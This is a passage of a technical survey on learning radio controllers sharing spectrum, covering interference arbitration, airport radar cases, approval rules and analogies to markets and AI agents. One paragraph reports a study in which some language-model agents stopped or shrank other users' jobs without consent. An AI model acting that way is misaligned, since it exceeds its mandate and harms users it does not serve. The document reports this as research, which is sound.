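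An over-the-air test used one indoor cell, four 5G devices and scripted programs instead of language models. The arbiter missed its 100-millisecond deadline in 10.7% of rounds. It then fell back on a simpler action it had already checked, and no limit was broken. The test does not settle whether such a run-time safeguard is enough for approval.

The guarantee depends on the arbiter's model of how settings affect performance, which an operator must keep accurate. The method covers only xApps. For rApps, the survey *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026) describes a system in which three language-model agents choose which programs to run together, taking into account conflicts between the programs.

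The table compares what each method needs from the programs.

| Method | What it must know about the programs | Controllers tested | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURA | The change that each one proposes | Fixed | Testbed with a simulated radio link, proof sketches |
| Profiling | The settings each one controls, and its behaviour alone in each condition | Random, fixed and learned | Emulator |
| Joint training | Intended actions, in training and in service | Learned | Simulation |
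| Merging | Observations, choices and probably scores | Learned | Simulation |
| Scheduling | How well each combination performs | Learned | Simulation |
| xTRUCE | The target that each one requests | Fixed and language models | Proof, simulation, over-the-air test |

Conflicts can also arise between the controllers that host these programs. Adamczyk and Kliks give the example of two fast controllers that manage adjacent areas and keep handing the same phone back and forth. They propose that such controllers share their current decisions through the slower controller above them. An arbiter that has information about only its own area cannot prevent such conflicts. The xTRUCE arbiter, for instance, treats the interference measured in the previous round as constant, so two xTRUCE arbiters in adjacent areas could still react to each other as the access points in the corridor did.

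## Protecting existing users and approving adaptive radios

An arbiter can settle conflicts inside one network, but an existing user receives the combined signals of every radio in range, whoever operates them. New radios can therefore harm that user collectively even if each one obeys its own limits. Anyone who approves an adaptive radio has to consider the combined signals and how they change when the radios respond to one another.

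### How permitted signals add up

Signals from separate transmitters are normally unrelated, so their powers add. N equal signals deliver N times the power of one, or 10 log₁₀(N) decibels (dB) more. Two transmitters deliver 3 dB more than one, ten deliver 10 dB more, and 100 deliver 20 dB more.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the federal government's use of spectrum, measured how much interference radars tolerate. Sanders, Drocella and colleagues (2019) give the results in *Lessons Learned from the Development and Deployment of 5 GHz Unlicensed National Information Infrastructure*. Radars began to lose targets when interference was 6 dB below the receiver's own noise, or about a quarter of it, and performed much worse when interference equaled the noise. If one device causes interference 6 dB below the noise, four such devices together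 equal the noise and 100 exceed it by 14 dB. To keep the combined interference from 100 devices 6 dB below the noise, each would have to stay 26 dB below it.

A planner who doesn't know which channels the devices will choose can assume they spread at random. The table shows the result for 100 devices and ten channels, one of which an existing user needs.

| How the devices choose | Devices on the existing user's channel | Interference compared with one device |
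|---|---|---|
| At random, on average | 10 | 10 dB more |
| At random, at a level exceeded less than once in 1,000 cases | 20 | 13 dB more |
| All prefer the same channel | 100 | 20 dB more |

A planner who allows for 20 devices has a comfortable margin if each device chooses independently, as the calculation assumes. Learned controllers with the same software and similar measurements do not choose independently. If the existing user's channel looks free to one, it probably looks free to all. The channel will often look free, because a satellite receiver may never transmit and a radar is silent between pulses. The three copies of sense-and-avoid in Elliott and colleagues' simulation chose nearly the same gap for a similar reason.

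Average load can also understate the peak. In the two-channel model, the number of radios on a channel swung between 88 and 12 out of 100. The average was 50, which is 17 dB above a single device, but in every second round the total would be about 2.5 dB above that average.

Learning can also help control total interference. Galindo-Serrano and Giupponi (2009), in *Aggregated interference control for cognitive radio networks based on multi-agent learning*, simulated base stations that shared a band with existing users. Each base station controlled its own cell and learned by Q-learning during operation. The base stations kept the total interference at the existing users' receivers within its limits without exchanging extra messages.

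In later simulations by Tondwalkar and Kwasinski, each radio's reward accounted for protecting the existing user, but one radio often broke the interference limit while experimenting. This is a general weakness of protecting an existing user through a reward, because a learner finds the limit partly by crossing it. Checking only the nearest link can also miss the total interference at a receiver farther away.

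A fixed power cap outside the learned controller protects the existing user even while the controller is learning, but it can hold stations to much less power than they could safely use. If up to 100 stations may transmit at once, each one's cap has to be 20 dB below what a single station could safely use, even when only three are active.

### Device limits, sensing and databases

Regulators rely on three main safeguards, sometimes in combination.

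| Safeguard | Who decides whether a radio may transmit | What the decision takes into account | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device limits | A laboratory, once, before sale | One device's power and stray signals | Too many compliant devices in one place |
| Sensing with a duty to vacate | Each radio, continuously | Signals that the radio can detect | An existing user that the radio does not detect |
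| Access database | The database, at each request | Registered existing users, the device's location and a model of signal loss | Wrong entries, a wrong model, or devices that never ask |

A device limit is easy to test because the laboratory needs only one sample, but it cannot control how many devices operate in an area because it applies to each device separately. In *Day Two Keynote*, a speech he gave as an FCC commissioner, Simington (2021) warned that radios can harm others while complying with their licences. Their operators may be able to prevent the harm only by using less than the licence allows.

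At 5 GHz, the sensing duty goes by the name of dynamic frequency selection. In the US version, an access point must:

1. Listen for radar for 60 seconds before using a channel.
2. Keep listening between data packets. It must react to radar signals above −62 dBm, which is about 0.6 billionths of a watt, or above −64 dBm if it is a more powerful device.
3. Move its whole network to another channel within 10 seconds of detecting radar, and transmit for no more than about 0.26 seconds in that time.
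4. Stay off the old channel for at least 30 minutes, then listen for 60 seconds again before returning.

The threshold relies on signals fading by the same amount in both directions, so a device that receives only a weak radar signal should cause only weak interference at the radar. Sanders and colleagues point out that only the access point has to listen for radar. If a hill hides the access point from the radar but one of its client devices has a clear view, the client can cause interference that the access point's measurement does not predict. They knew of no case in which this had happened.

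As described, the calculation also compares one device with one radar. If ten devices are each just below the threshold, and each delivers interference 6 dB below the radar's noise, their combined interference is 4 dB above the noise.

The duty to vacate can also set off a chain reaction like the one described earlier for Wi-Fi. When a radar comes on, every access point that detects it must leave the channel within the same ten seconds. If they all follow the same rule, they may crowd onto the same new channel, and their 30-minute timers will then expire together. Choosing the new channel at random and adding a random wait before returning would reduce both effects.

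With a database, radios can share spectrum without having to detect a faint signal. In the US 3.5 GHz band, a system of databases protects existing users first and holders of priority licences second, and lets general users have what is left. In the 6 GHz band, a database directs more powerful Wi-Fi devices away from existing microwave and broadcasting links. Low-power indoor devices don't consult it, because the rules rely on walls to weaken their signals.

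The minutes of the FCC advisory council's December meeting (FCC, 2024) record no reported interference to existing users under the 6 GHz rules. This is encouraging evidence from deployed equipment, although interference goes unreported when nobody traces it. The minutes also mention customers who buy 6 GHz Wi-Fi equipment without understanding that they are allowed to use it only indoors.

Slides from the FCC's *Technological Advisory Council Meeting* (2024) describe all current sharing systems as essentially "open-loop", meaning that users who suffer interference send no feedback to those who cause it. Planners compensate with large safety margins, which waste spectrum. The council's working group favoured closed-loop systems, in which users exchange measurements and adjust. This could recover much of the wasted spectrum, but it would connect many controllers through delayed feedback, so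 designers would have to check step sizes and delays as they would for any other group of learners.

More realistic models have a similar drawback. According to the slides, newer 3.5 GHz models account for how much of the time each station transmits. If a model assumes that each of 100 stations transmits 20% of the time, it counts an average of 20 transmitting at once, which is 13 dB above a single station. If learned controllers settle into transmitting at the same moments, the peak is 20 dB above a single station, or 7 dB above the model's average.

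Even a database that perfectly protects higher-ranking users may not settle conflicts among users of equal rank. Wi-Fi networks at 6 GHz still compete with each other through listen-before-talk. At 3.5 GHz, the working group advised the FCC not to regulate general users beyond the existing rules. Operators in either band should therefore expect to deal with congestion and cascades among themselves.

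### Interference to airport weather radar

The failure of sensing at airports in the US and Puerto Rico is well documented. Weather radars there detect wind shear, a sudden change in wind that can bring down an aircraft during take-off or landing. Carroll, Sanders and colleagues (2010), in *Case Study*, cite at least 32 accidents and incidents involving wind shear between 1964 and 1986, with more than 600 deaths. By 2010, 45 airports had these radars, which operate at 5,600–5,650 MHz.

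The FCC approved the first 5 GHz devices with radar sensing in 2006, after about ten years of preparation by government and industry. Many buyers were small internet providers, which used the devices outdoors to connect remote sites. In early 2009, the Federal Aviation Administration reported interference to several of its radars, including those near New York and in San Juan, Puerto Rico.

That March, government engineers spent 12 days in San Juan. Interference had blacked out zones of the radar's display in ten directions, hiding the weather there. The engineers took the receiver apart and measured the signals at three points inside it. They then worked with a local FCC agent to find the transmitters on towers and rooftops. Carroll and colleagues traced the interference to devices from several manufacturers, all of which had the sensing function that should have prevented it.

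Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the interference cases to two problems, one of which was tampering. Operators found that setting a device's country menu to Brazil, for example, turned off radar sensing and the delays that came with it. Some also fitted stronger antennas than the rules allowed.

The other problem was that some unmodified devices failed to detect the radar. They had passed their laboratory tests, but the test signals did not cover the radars' real behaviour well enough, even though one was designed to imitate this type of weather radar, with 18 one-microsecond pulses spaced 1,428 microseconds apart.

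In 2008, NTIA and the FCC found that a software update that should not have affected sensing had stopped a certified product from detecting radar. Some operators used equipment that had no sensing function. TV Technology's *FCC Fines AT&T $25,000 for Errant Broadband Transmitter* describes a device in San Juan that transmitted at 5,605 MHz, although it was certified only for 5,735–5,840 MHz. AT&T disputed the finding, but FCC agents had tracked the signal to AT&T's transmitter.

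The FCC suspended certification of new devices for nearly three years. Between 2007 and September 2019, it took 53 enforcement actions over such violations, 22 of them against companies in Puerto Rico. Halm (2013) reports a proposed penalty of $202,000 for Towerstream, an internet provider whose devices had repeatedly interfered with airport radars. Fines did not end the problem. In August 2019, ten years after the engineers' visit to San Juan, the FCC proposed fines of $25,000 each for three more Puerto Rican providers, according to Next TV's *FCC Cites WISPs for Alleged Interference with Weather Systems*.

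At first, operators stopped the interference by moving their devices to other frequencies by hand, which defeated the purpose of automatic sensing. The longer-term remedies were more thorough:

- Manufacturers had to lock the country setting on devices sold in the US.
- Devices had to detect radar over a wider range of frequencies.
- The FCC and NTIA improved the test signals.
- A stricter measurement method in effect lowered the limit on stray signals by about 10 dB.
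- From 2014, manufacturers had to secure all device software against modification.

When Sanders and colleagues wrote in 2019, most software updates still did not require a new test, and manufacturers' engineers rarely had the equipment to test sensing themselves. So the only sure way to learn whether an update had broken sensing was to release the update and wait for interference.

Sanders and colleagues do not list interaction between adapting devices among the causes. The devices followed a fixed rule, and many interfered with the radar because they failed to adapt at all. The San Juan radar, whose beam was only 0.55 degrees wide, showed interference in ten separate directions, which looks more like individual strong sources than the sum of many weak ones. The case is therefore direct evidence about testing, updates and tampering in a deployed system, but it is a warning about learned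 controllers only by analogy.

Sanders and colleagues observe that developers tend to build devices that meet the test and no more. A controller trained on the test signals could likewise learn only to pass the test, so a tester should keep some signals out of the training data. A radio that continues to learn in service also changes its behaviour without a new test, much as devices did after those software updates.

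### What regulators and advisers have proposed

In its 2020 work on AI, published in January 2021, the FCC Technological Advisory Council recommended policies for the safe use of AI in networks under the heading "Keep humans in control of the loop". It also proposed pilot projects, including one on self-organising networks and another on using AI to assess interference.

Simington was more doubtful later that year. He noted that computers had mastered chess by playing against themselves, but the rules of chess are fixed and those of spectrum are harder to define. A system that allocates frequencies from moment to moment would need to learn from a large record of past sharing decisions, and he did not know where that record would come from. The system would also need a definition of efficiency, and spectrum users often disagree in good faith about what counts as efficient.

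This second doubt applies to every reward discussed so far. Rewarding total throughput, service to the worst-served user or protection of a radar can produce very different channel plans, and more data cannot settle which plan a regulator should want. Simington did not reject the technology, however. Broadband Breakfast's *Artificial Intelligence for Spectrum Sharing 'Not Far Off,' Says FCC Chair Rosenworcel* quotes him as saying that most visions of shared spectrum depend on some use of machine learning in automated frequency coordination.

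In 2023, the FCC published a statement that radios using AI can work together without a central authority deciding the best use of spectrum everywhere. It cited DARPA's challenge as support, although the two leading teams in the challenge had found trained algorithms of limited use.

The council discussed approval in more detail in its December 2024 slides. It expected that rules based on hard formulas and power limits might eventually give way to "statements of behaviors and intent". It suggested meetings to work out how to write such rules and how to build safeguard limits into AI software. It also advised the FCC to adapt an existing framework for testing AI and apply it to components as well as whole systems. Testing would continue after deployment so that operators could retrain or replace a model when conditions changed.

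A rule about behaviour could control the combined interference from many radios, which a power limit cannot. For example, it could require any 100 copies of a product, operating together, to keep their total interference at least 6 dB below a radar's noise. But a laboratory could no longer certify the product from one sample, and the manufacturer would have no control over other companies' devices nearby. The advisers also described fully automatic sharing as a long-term goal beyond the technology of the day.

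The council approved its final reports in August 2025. The reports recommended that the FCC encourage robust standards so that networks using AI can work together, according to Communications Daily's *Major Nations Taking Different Approaches to Spur 6G*. They also suggested building digital twins, detailed software copies of a network, to test uses of spectrum before deployment. In *ORI's Contribution to FCC Technological Advisory Council* (2025), Open Research Institute, a council member, called for a new model of spectrum management that combines AI automation with market mechanisms. These recommendations do not bind manufacturers. The FCC planned to recharter the council, with work to start in early 2026.

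The council's 2024 slides describe British and European studies of how mobile networks and Wi-Fi could share the upper 6 GHz band. One option separates indoor from outdoor use, and another varies how much spectrum each gets. Both options concern who may use the band, regardless of what kind of controller the radios have. The slides also list the EU's AI Act among the frameworks that a telecoms testing scheme could draw on.

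International standards bodies have concentrated on architecture. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, a September 2026 survey by Belter and Głąbowski, cites an ITU recommendation on how to fit machine learning into future networks and an ETSI framework for networks that run without human intervention. It also cites another survey, which found that the main barrier to full autonomy under the ETSI framework is the lack of ways to assure safe operation across different parts of a network.

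### What to put in an approval file

Belter and Głąbowski mainly argue that two controllers can each make an acceptable decision and still cause trouble together. A decision can also become unsafe after approval if the conditions it depends on change. An approval file should therefore record those conditions as well as the test results. The table lists a practical minimum.

| Entry | What to record |
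|---|---|
| Tested population and density | Number of radios, mix of manufacturers and software versions, distances, and total interference at the existing user's receiver |
| Update policy | Which changes need a new joint test, who approves them, and which functions no update may alter |
| Fallback settings | The channel and power each radio uses if the learned controller is switched off |
| Logs | Software version, setting changes and their reasons, radar detections, and the measurements behind each decision |
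| Stop mechanism | Who can stop the radios, how quickly, and what happens to a radio that is offline |
| Runtime checks | The conditions assumed in the tests, how the radios monitor them, and what happens when one no longer holds |

The approval holds only up to the tested density, so a denser site needs a new test. Sanders and colleagues conclude that it would have been wise to introduce the 5 GHz devices at a few sites near radars first and correct the tests before general sale. The same precaution would make sense for learned controllers, because the first sites would show how real neighbours respond.

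For a frozen policy, each new set of parameters should count as a software update and go through the joint tests again. A manufacturer cannot test every future version of a radio that keeps learning, so radar detection and power caps should sit in separate software that the learned controller cannot change. The radio should also save its parameters regularly, so that an investigator can reconstruct what it had learned when a fault occurred. Even for ordinary software, Sanders and colleagues found it difficult to compare the version in use with the one the FCC had certified.

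Belter and Głąbowski describe Simplex, a long-established fallback design that pairs an advanced controller with a simpler one, which takes over when the system detects unsafe behaviour. With radios, the simple controller also needs to be tested in a group, because if every radio falls back to the same default channel, the safeguard creates the worst case in the earlier table. Each radio could instead store its own fallback channel, chosen at random from those that no existing user needs, or stop transmitting if there is none.

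If radios switch from learning to fallback above 60 neighbours and return to learning at 60, those with about 60 neighbours may keep alternating between the two modes. Requiring the count to fall to 50 before they return, or setting a minimum time in each mode, would prevent this.

A remote stop command does not reach a radio that has lost its connection. It is safer to give each radio a permission that expires, so that it stops transmitting unless it renews the permission, for example every hour. But a failed server would then eventually silence every radio. When the server recovered, they would all restart at once unless each waited for a random time.

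Runtime checks test whether the assumptions behind the approval still hold. In the two-channel model, a delay of one round cut the stability limit from 75 radios to 37, so a stable group of 50 would begin to swing between channels if a network fault delayed its measurements by one round. A check that only counted radios would miss this, so the file should also set a maximum age for measurements.

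Belter and Głąbowski propose extending this idea to a whole network. Each decision would carry a record of the assumptions it depends on, and a separate layer would monitor those assumptions and resolve conflicts between decisions. They note that a digital twin can predict the likely effect of an action but cannot by itself decide whether to allow it. Their proposal is an initial design, and the open problems they list include experimental evaluation and the delay that such checks would add.

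Such a layer would also need information that competing operators may not share. An operator can estimate the number of neighbouring radios by listening, but usually cannot find out their step sizes or when their software last changed. The checks should therefore include symptoms that any operator can measure, such as a sudden rise in how often its own radios change channel.

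## Comparing spectrum with other systems of interacting learners

Engineers have little field experience with large groups of learning radios, so they may want to borrow evidence from fields where automated agents already interact. Four questions help to judge whether a comparison is useful:

1. Do the agents draw on a shared resource that can run short?
2. Does one agent's action change what the others observe or earn?
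3. How long does an action take to affect the others' decisions, and how often do they decide in the meantime?
4. Did the agents learn, or do they follow fixed rules?

The comparison fails if the answer to either of the first two questions is no. For example, a thousand copies of a spam filter may all miss the same message, but no copy's decision changes what the others receive. The answers to the other two questions determine which lessons carry over. A designer can learn about feedback from a failure among agents with fixed rules, but not about exploration.

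| System | Shared resource | How an action reaches the others | Delay | Learned or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radios in a band | Room on each channel | Interference | Milliseconds to minutes | Both |
| Share traders in 2010 | Orders waiting to buy | Prices and trading volume | Seconds to a minute | Mostly fixed |
| Internet senders | Capacity of a link | Queues and lost packets | One round trip | Both |
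| Providers that set prices | Customers and spectrum | Customers change provider | One pricing round | Learned |
| AI agents | Budgets, calendars, servers | Less capacity left, messages | One or more decisions | Trained in advance |

What the agents want also matters. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to reach it. In conflict, agents with different goals end up with a result that could be improved for some of them without making any of the others worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate where the public wants them to compete.

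Two radios that keep switching together between two equal channels are miscoordinating, because both would do better on separate channels. The two links that spread their power over a whole band are in conflict, because splitting the band would serve both better but each gains by breaking the split. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, including destabilising dynamics, which covers feedback loops, cycles and the kind of chaos already described for routing games.

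### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes on 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) analyses trading records for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

At 2:32 pm, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast automated traders bought some of these contracts and soon resold them, which raised the volume and let the program sell faster.

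If each contract the program sells changes hands m times within a minute, the sale adds m to the volume and 0.09m to the program's sales in the next minute. This feedback becomes dangerous when m is 12 or more, because the sales then keep growing even if nobody else wants to sell. During the crash, volume had become a poor measure of how much buyers were willing to absorb. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, in the trade publication FOW, cites the official finding that fast traders exchanged about 27,000 contracts in roughly 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

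The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts in total, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the fastest traders made the 2010 Flash Crash worse but did not cause it. These traders used 16 accounts, and as prices fell they managed their holdings in much the same way as on the three previous days. An engineer who had checked each trading program on an ordinary day would probably have found nothing wrong. Similarly, testing a radio alone can miss problems that appear only when it operates in a group.

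The pause is encouraging evidence for trading halts, but it is a single event, and low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. The pause also applied to only one market, and some individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from 2:40 prices.

A radio network can fail in the same way as the selling program if it treats activity as demand. For instance, H3C's access points look for a new channel when retransmissions pass a threshold, but neighbours reacting to each other can also cause retransmissions. An operator should therefore measure delivered data as well as traffic on the air.

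The closest equivalent to a trading halt is to freeze the radios' settings while they continue to transmit, because stopping all transmissions would itself cause an outage. The earlier precautions about radar and random restart times also apply to a freeze. Like the pause in 2010, a freeze will achieve less if it leaves out networks that interact with the frozen ones.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses, a return to earlier strategies, or limits on how much and how often agents learn. They also suggest limiting the number of agents that interact. In the two-channel model of joint learning, the last two proposals would limit the step size and the number of radios, which together determine whether the group is stable.

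### Learned senders on an internet link

Congestion control is the software that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. If senders together exceed a link's capacity, a queue builds up and the link eventually drops packets. Each sender learns of this about one round trip later, often tens of milliseconds. Radios sharing a channel interact in a very similar way.

TCP's classic congestion-control rule raises the sending rate by a fixed amount every round trip and halves it after a loss. Suppose two senders using this rule share a 100 Mbit/s link with no queue, and both detect every loss. They start at 80 and 20 Mbit/s. After the first loss they drop to 40 and 10, then each adds 25 before the link is full again at 65 and 35. After the next loss they halve their rates and climb again, to 57.5 and 42.5. The gap between them halves with each loss, although they exchange no messages.

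A controller trained alone on the link could learn to cut its rate by only 10% after a loss. Its average rate would be 95 Mbit/s, compared with 75 for the classic rule, so it would do better in any test with a single sender. But if it shares the link with a classic sender, it settles at a peak of 83 Mbit/s and the classic sender at 17, even though it has learned nothing about its neighbour.

Starvation can occur even between identical controllers. If both raise and lower their rates by the same percentages, the ratio between their rates never changes. A newcomer that starts at 1 Mbit/s beside a sender at 99 Mbit/s will keep about 1% of the link. Large steps also cause oscillation. If both senders raise their rates by 25% just as the link fills, they overshoot by 25 Mbit/s before either can react, then have to cut back sharply.

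Unequal delays also cause unfairness. Under the classic rule, a sender with a 10-millisecond round trip raises its rate ten times as often as one with a 100-millisecond round trip. If both halve their rates at the same times, the sender with the shorter round trip gets about ten times as much capacity. A radio that updates more often than its neighbours may have a similar advantage.

These figures come from calculations for fixed responses, which a frozen policy might resemble, not from measurements of trained controllers. They show which problems to test for, but not how common those problems are. The joint tests described earlier for radios would also suit internet senders, with unequal round-trip times added.

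### Providers that learn to keep prices high

Learning agents can also cause harm without instability. In *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum*, Zai and Berry (2026) simulated wireless companies that compete for customers. An established provider has its own band, and newer providers share another. Customers choose the provider with the lowest total of price and congestion cost. Each provider learns by DQN, the neural-network form of Q-learning described earlier, and can base its choice on what everyone did in recent rounds. The providers exchange no messages and do not know how demand depends on price.

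Zai and Berry compared competition in which providers set prices with competition in which they decided how many customers to serve and the market determined the price. The table shows average results for two providers without congestion, on a scale where a price of 1 would leave no customers.

| Form of competition | Price at equilibrium | Prices learned | Price that maximises joint revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
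| Providers set prices | 0 | 0.23 and 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Providers set quantities | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0.50 |

Providers learned to behave almost exactly as they would in equilibrium when they set quantities, but ended up about halfway to full collusion when they set prices. Customers paid slightly less than the average listed price because they could buy from the cheaper provider. The providers' total sales imply that the lower of the two prices averaged about 0.16.

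With congestion, providers that set quantities again stayed close to equilibrium. Among those that set prices, the established provider also stayed close, but the newer ones learned to charge more. Providers that could not observe past prices instead learned to charge the lowest price allowed, and prices rose as the recorded history grew longer. Zai and Berry say they will compare DQN with actor-critic, another type of algorithm, but they report results only for DQN, so their simulations don't show whether the choice of algorithm matters.

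Zai and Berry's companion paper, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion* (2026), considers providers that all share one resource. In an example with two providers that remembered two rounds, both learned to charge 0.15, the second-lowest of the ten available prices. This is below the average price in the runs without congestion, which suggests that congestion restrained prices, although other settings may also have differed.

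A price of 0.15 need not involve collusion in the usual sense. With two providers, each earns 0.032 at that price, and one that cuts its price to 0.05 wins every customer but earns only 0.024. Neither has a reason to change its price, so 0.15 is an ordinary equilibrium. With three providers, each would earn only 0.021 at 0.15, so undercutting is more profitable. In the three-provider example, the price fell to 0.05.

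Two providers reached a price of 0.35 when they stopped exploring sooner, with the rate of exploration falling to a tenth of its starting value after about 22 episodes instead of 229. Undercutting would have been immediately profitable at that price, so something else must have kept the price up. The providers may have learned that a cut would provoke retaliation, or they may have stopped experimenting before discovering that undercutting was profitable. Zai and Berry show only one example, which is too little to distinguish the two explanations.

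The effect on the public is also more complicated than the word "collusion" suggests. The table applies the model's demand and congestion formulas to a resource with a capacity of 1. The customers' gain is what they would have been willing to pay, minus the price and the congestion cost.

| Price | Customers served | Customers' gain | Providers' revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.137 |
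| 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.154 |
| 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.053 | 0.114 | 0.167 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.156 |

Raising the price from 0.05 to 0.15 increases total welfare by 13%, because fewer customers means less congestion. This matches a result in Zai and Berry's shared-spectrum paper, where total welfare at the competitive equilibrium was 0.886 times the total the learners reached. Customers as a group lose 20% of their gain at 0.15 and more than half at 0.35, but a regulator who looked only at total welfare would approve of both increases.

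When pricing algorithms settle on harmful prices, an alarm for oscillation would not go off. A regulator would have to compare the settled prices with a competitive benchmark to detect the problem. Engineers face the same difficulty when one radio has learned to transmit constantly and its neighbours have learned to stay silent.

Learners that remember each other's behaviour can retaliate, which can help or hurt. In Etkin and colleagues' scheme, the threat of retaliation keeps each link in its own half of the band, and both get better service. The same kind of threat could keep two providers from lowering their prices, at their customers' expense. A designer who gives radios a memory of their neighbours' choices should therefore ask who benefits when the radios cooperate.

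### AI agents that share servers and budgets

Programs built on large language models increasingly act for users and often need the same resources. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, studied a case that closely resembles channel choice. Sixteen agents each had one job and could send it to either of two simulated servers. Server A could handle six jobs per round and server B two, so a perfect split would finish all 16 jobs in two rounds.

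In one test, the agents could see how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. All 16 first chose server A. The ten that A rejected moved to server B, and the eight still waiting returned to A. The last two jobs finished in the fourth round. This happened in all 12 groups. When the agents could not see the counts, most of those rejected tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner. Seeing the counts slowed the group because all the agents responded to them in the same way.

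Shared information was much more useful after a failure. In another test, A broke down and recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable. With one OpenAI model, the agents missed 61% of their deadlines. Adding a short explanation that A might recover reduced this to 7%, while a reminder of the existing rules reduced it only to 52%. Radios face a similar problem when a neighbour has left a good channel but the radios' records still mark it as occupied.

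The agents could find free capacity and still use it poorly as a group. When nine jobs remained and the agents learned that a request to A had succeeded, every agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A in all 24 trials. Six jobs finished, although the two servers could have completed eight. Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. With two other models, groups whose members had different numbers spread out more and completed more jobs than groups whose members shared one number.

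Identical radios could break ties in a similar way, with each using its existing serial number to decide which of several equally good channels to try first.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single agent that serves every user with a team of agents, one for each user. It tests up to five leading models in four simulated settings. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when team members could message each other.

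| Setting | What the users share | What the score measures | One agent for all | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs | A computing budget | Value of completed work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Machines that test code before a deadline | Value of merged changes, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |
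| Group orders and bookings | A cart or booking | How often one user's specific request is met | About twice the team's rate | – |

The agent serving everyone could see all the requests, which accounts for some of its advantage. Another problem in the research setting was that many agents in large teams did nothing. When teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents based on some other models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher overall, so a total score could hide the harm to individual users.

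Direct messages between agents did not always help. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without them (81% compared with 70% in matched runs). In the group-order setting, one agent often placed the order before reading a message it had already received. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases unchanged, 46% succeeded, compared with 73% when they blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The AURA arbiter's dwell time serves a similar purpose in a cellular network.

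Appointing a leader helped the research teams, especially when the leader was told to rank jobs by value. In the group-order setting, letting only a leader check out was hardly better than rerunning the case. A designer therefore needs to know why a group fails before choosing a remedy. A central controller can already act as the single agent within one company's Wi-Fi network, but no company has the authority to direct its competitors' radios in an unlicensed band.

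Simple agents sometimes do better than sophisticated ones. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, gives the example of hospital devices that share a wireless channel. Johnson simulated seven agents, each with a small language model that predicted demand. Some versions also learned whether to follow or oppose the prediction, and the most elaborate formed groups. If too many agents tried to use the resource at once, every agent that tried lost, much as in a radio collision.

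When the resource had room for only one agent, the most elaborate version overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. Agents that each tried at random with probability 1/7 would overload it in about 26%. The more sophisticated agents did better when there was room for more than about half the group. However, the random rule requires knowing the capacity and the number of agents, and the other agents knew neither, so the comparison reflects this difference in knowledge as well as the harm from sophistication. It also counts only overloads, so it favours agents that stay silent.

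*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes excessive total demand from monopolisation, in which a few agents capture most of a resource. Among radios, the first corresponds to congestion and the second to starvation. A limit on total use may relieve congestion, but it does not ensure that every radio gets a share.

None of these groups retrained its language models during the tests, although Johnson's agents could adjust how they used the predictions. The experiments therefore most closely resemble radios with frozen policies and provide little evidence about radios that update their policies after every transmission.

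### Where radio differs

Interference is local, whereas traders in a market all see the same price. A disturbance among radios usually has to spread from neighbour to neighbour, so an operator may be able to stop it by freezing a few radios. But the operator has no single measure of trouble across a whole city, and no exchange can pause every radio. Interference can also be one-way. A trader who drives a price down receives less for the next sale, but a radio that ruins a neighbour's reception may notice no change.

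Many radio decisions also happen too quickly for the kind of negotiation AI agents use. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys control systems in which a language model makes decisions over seconds to minutes while a faster controller acts within milliseconds. If a radio acts every 10 milliseconds, a model that takes five seconds to reply misses 500 decisions. Such a model could set a channel plan or a power limit, but it should not control individual transmissions. In Du and Chan's framework, the last instruction stays in force if the model fails to reply. That would be unsafe when a radar has just appeared on the radio's channel, so the faster controller must be responsible for leaving the channel.

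The right length for a pause also differs between fields. A five-second pause was enough for the E-mini to stabilise, but it would be a long interruption for a power controller, and it is shorter than the feedback delay of the two agents that shared a cellular base station. A radio engineer should choose the length by measuring how long a change takes to affect the other radios' decisions.

Power limits prevent some of the extremes seen in markets. A radio cannot exceed its hardware's maximum power, and its signal weakens with distance, so each device can do only limited damage. But these limits do not cap the combined signal from many devices, and a group can remain at maximum power indefinitely with poor service, as the three-link power example showed.

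Overload can reduce throughput more for radios than for servers or internet links. In Ezaki and colleagues' simulation, a server that received nine requests still completed six of them. If nine nearby radios transmit at once on the same channel, all nine signals may collide and fail to get through. A learning rule that wastes a quarter of the capacity of two servers could therefore waste nearly all of a radio channel.
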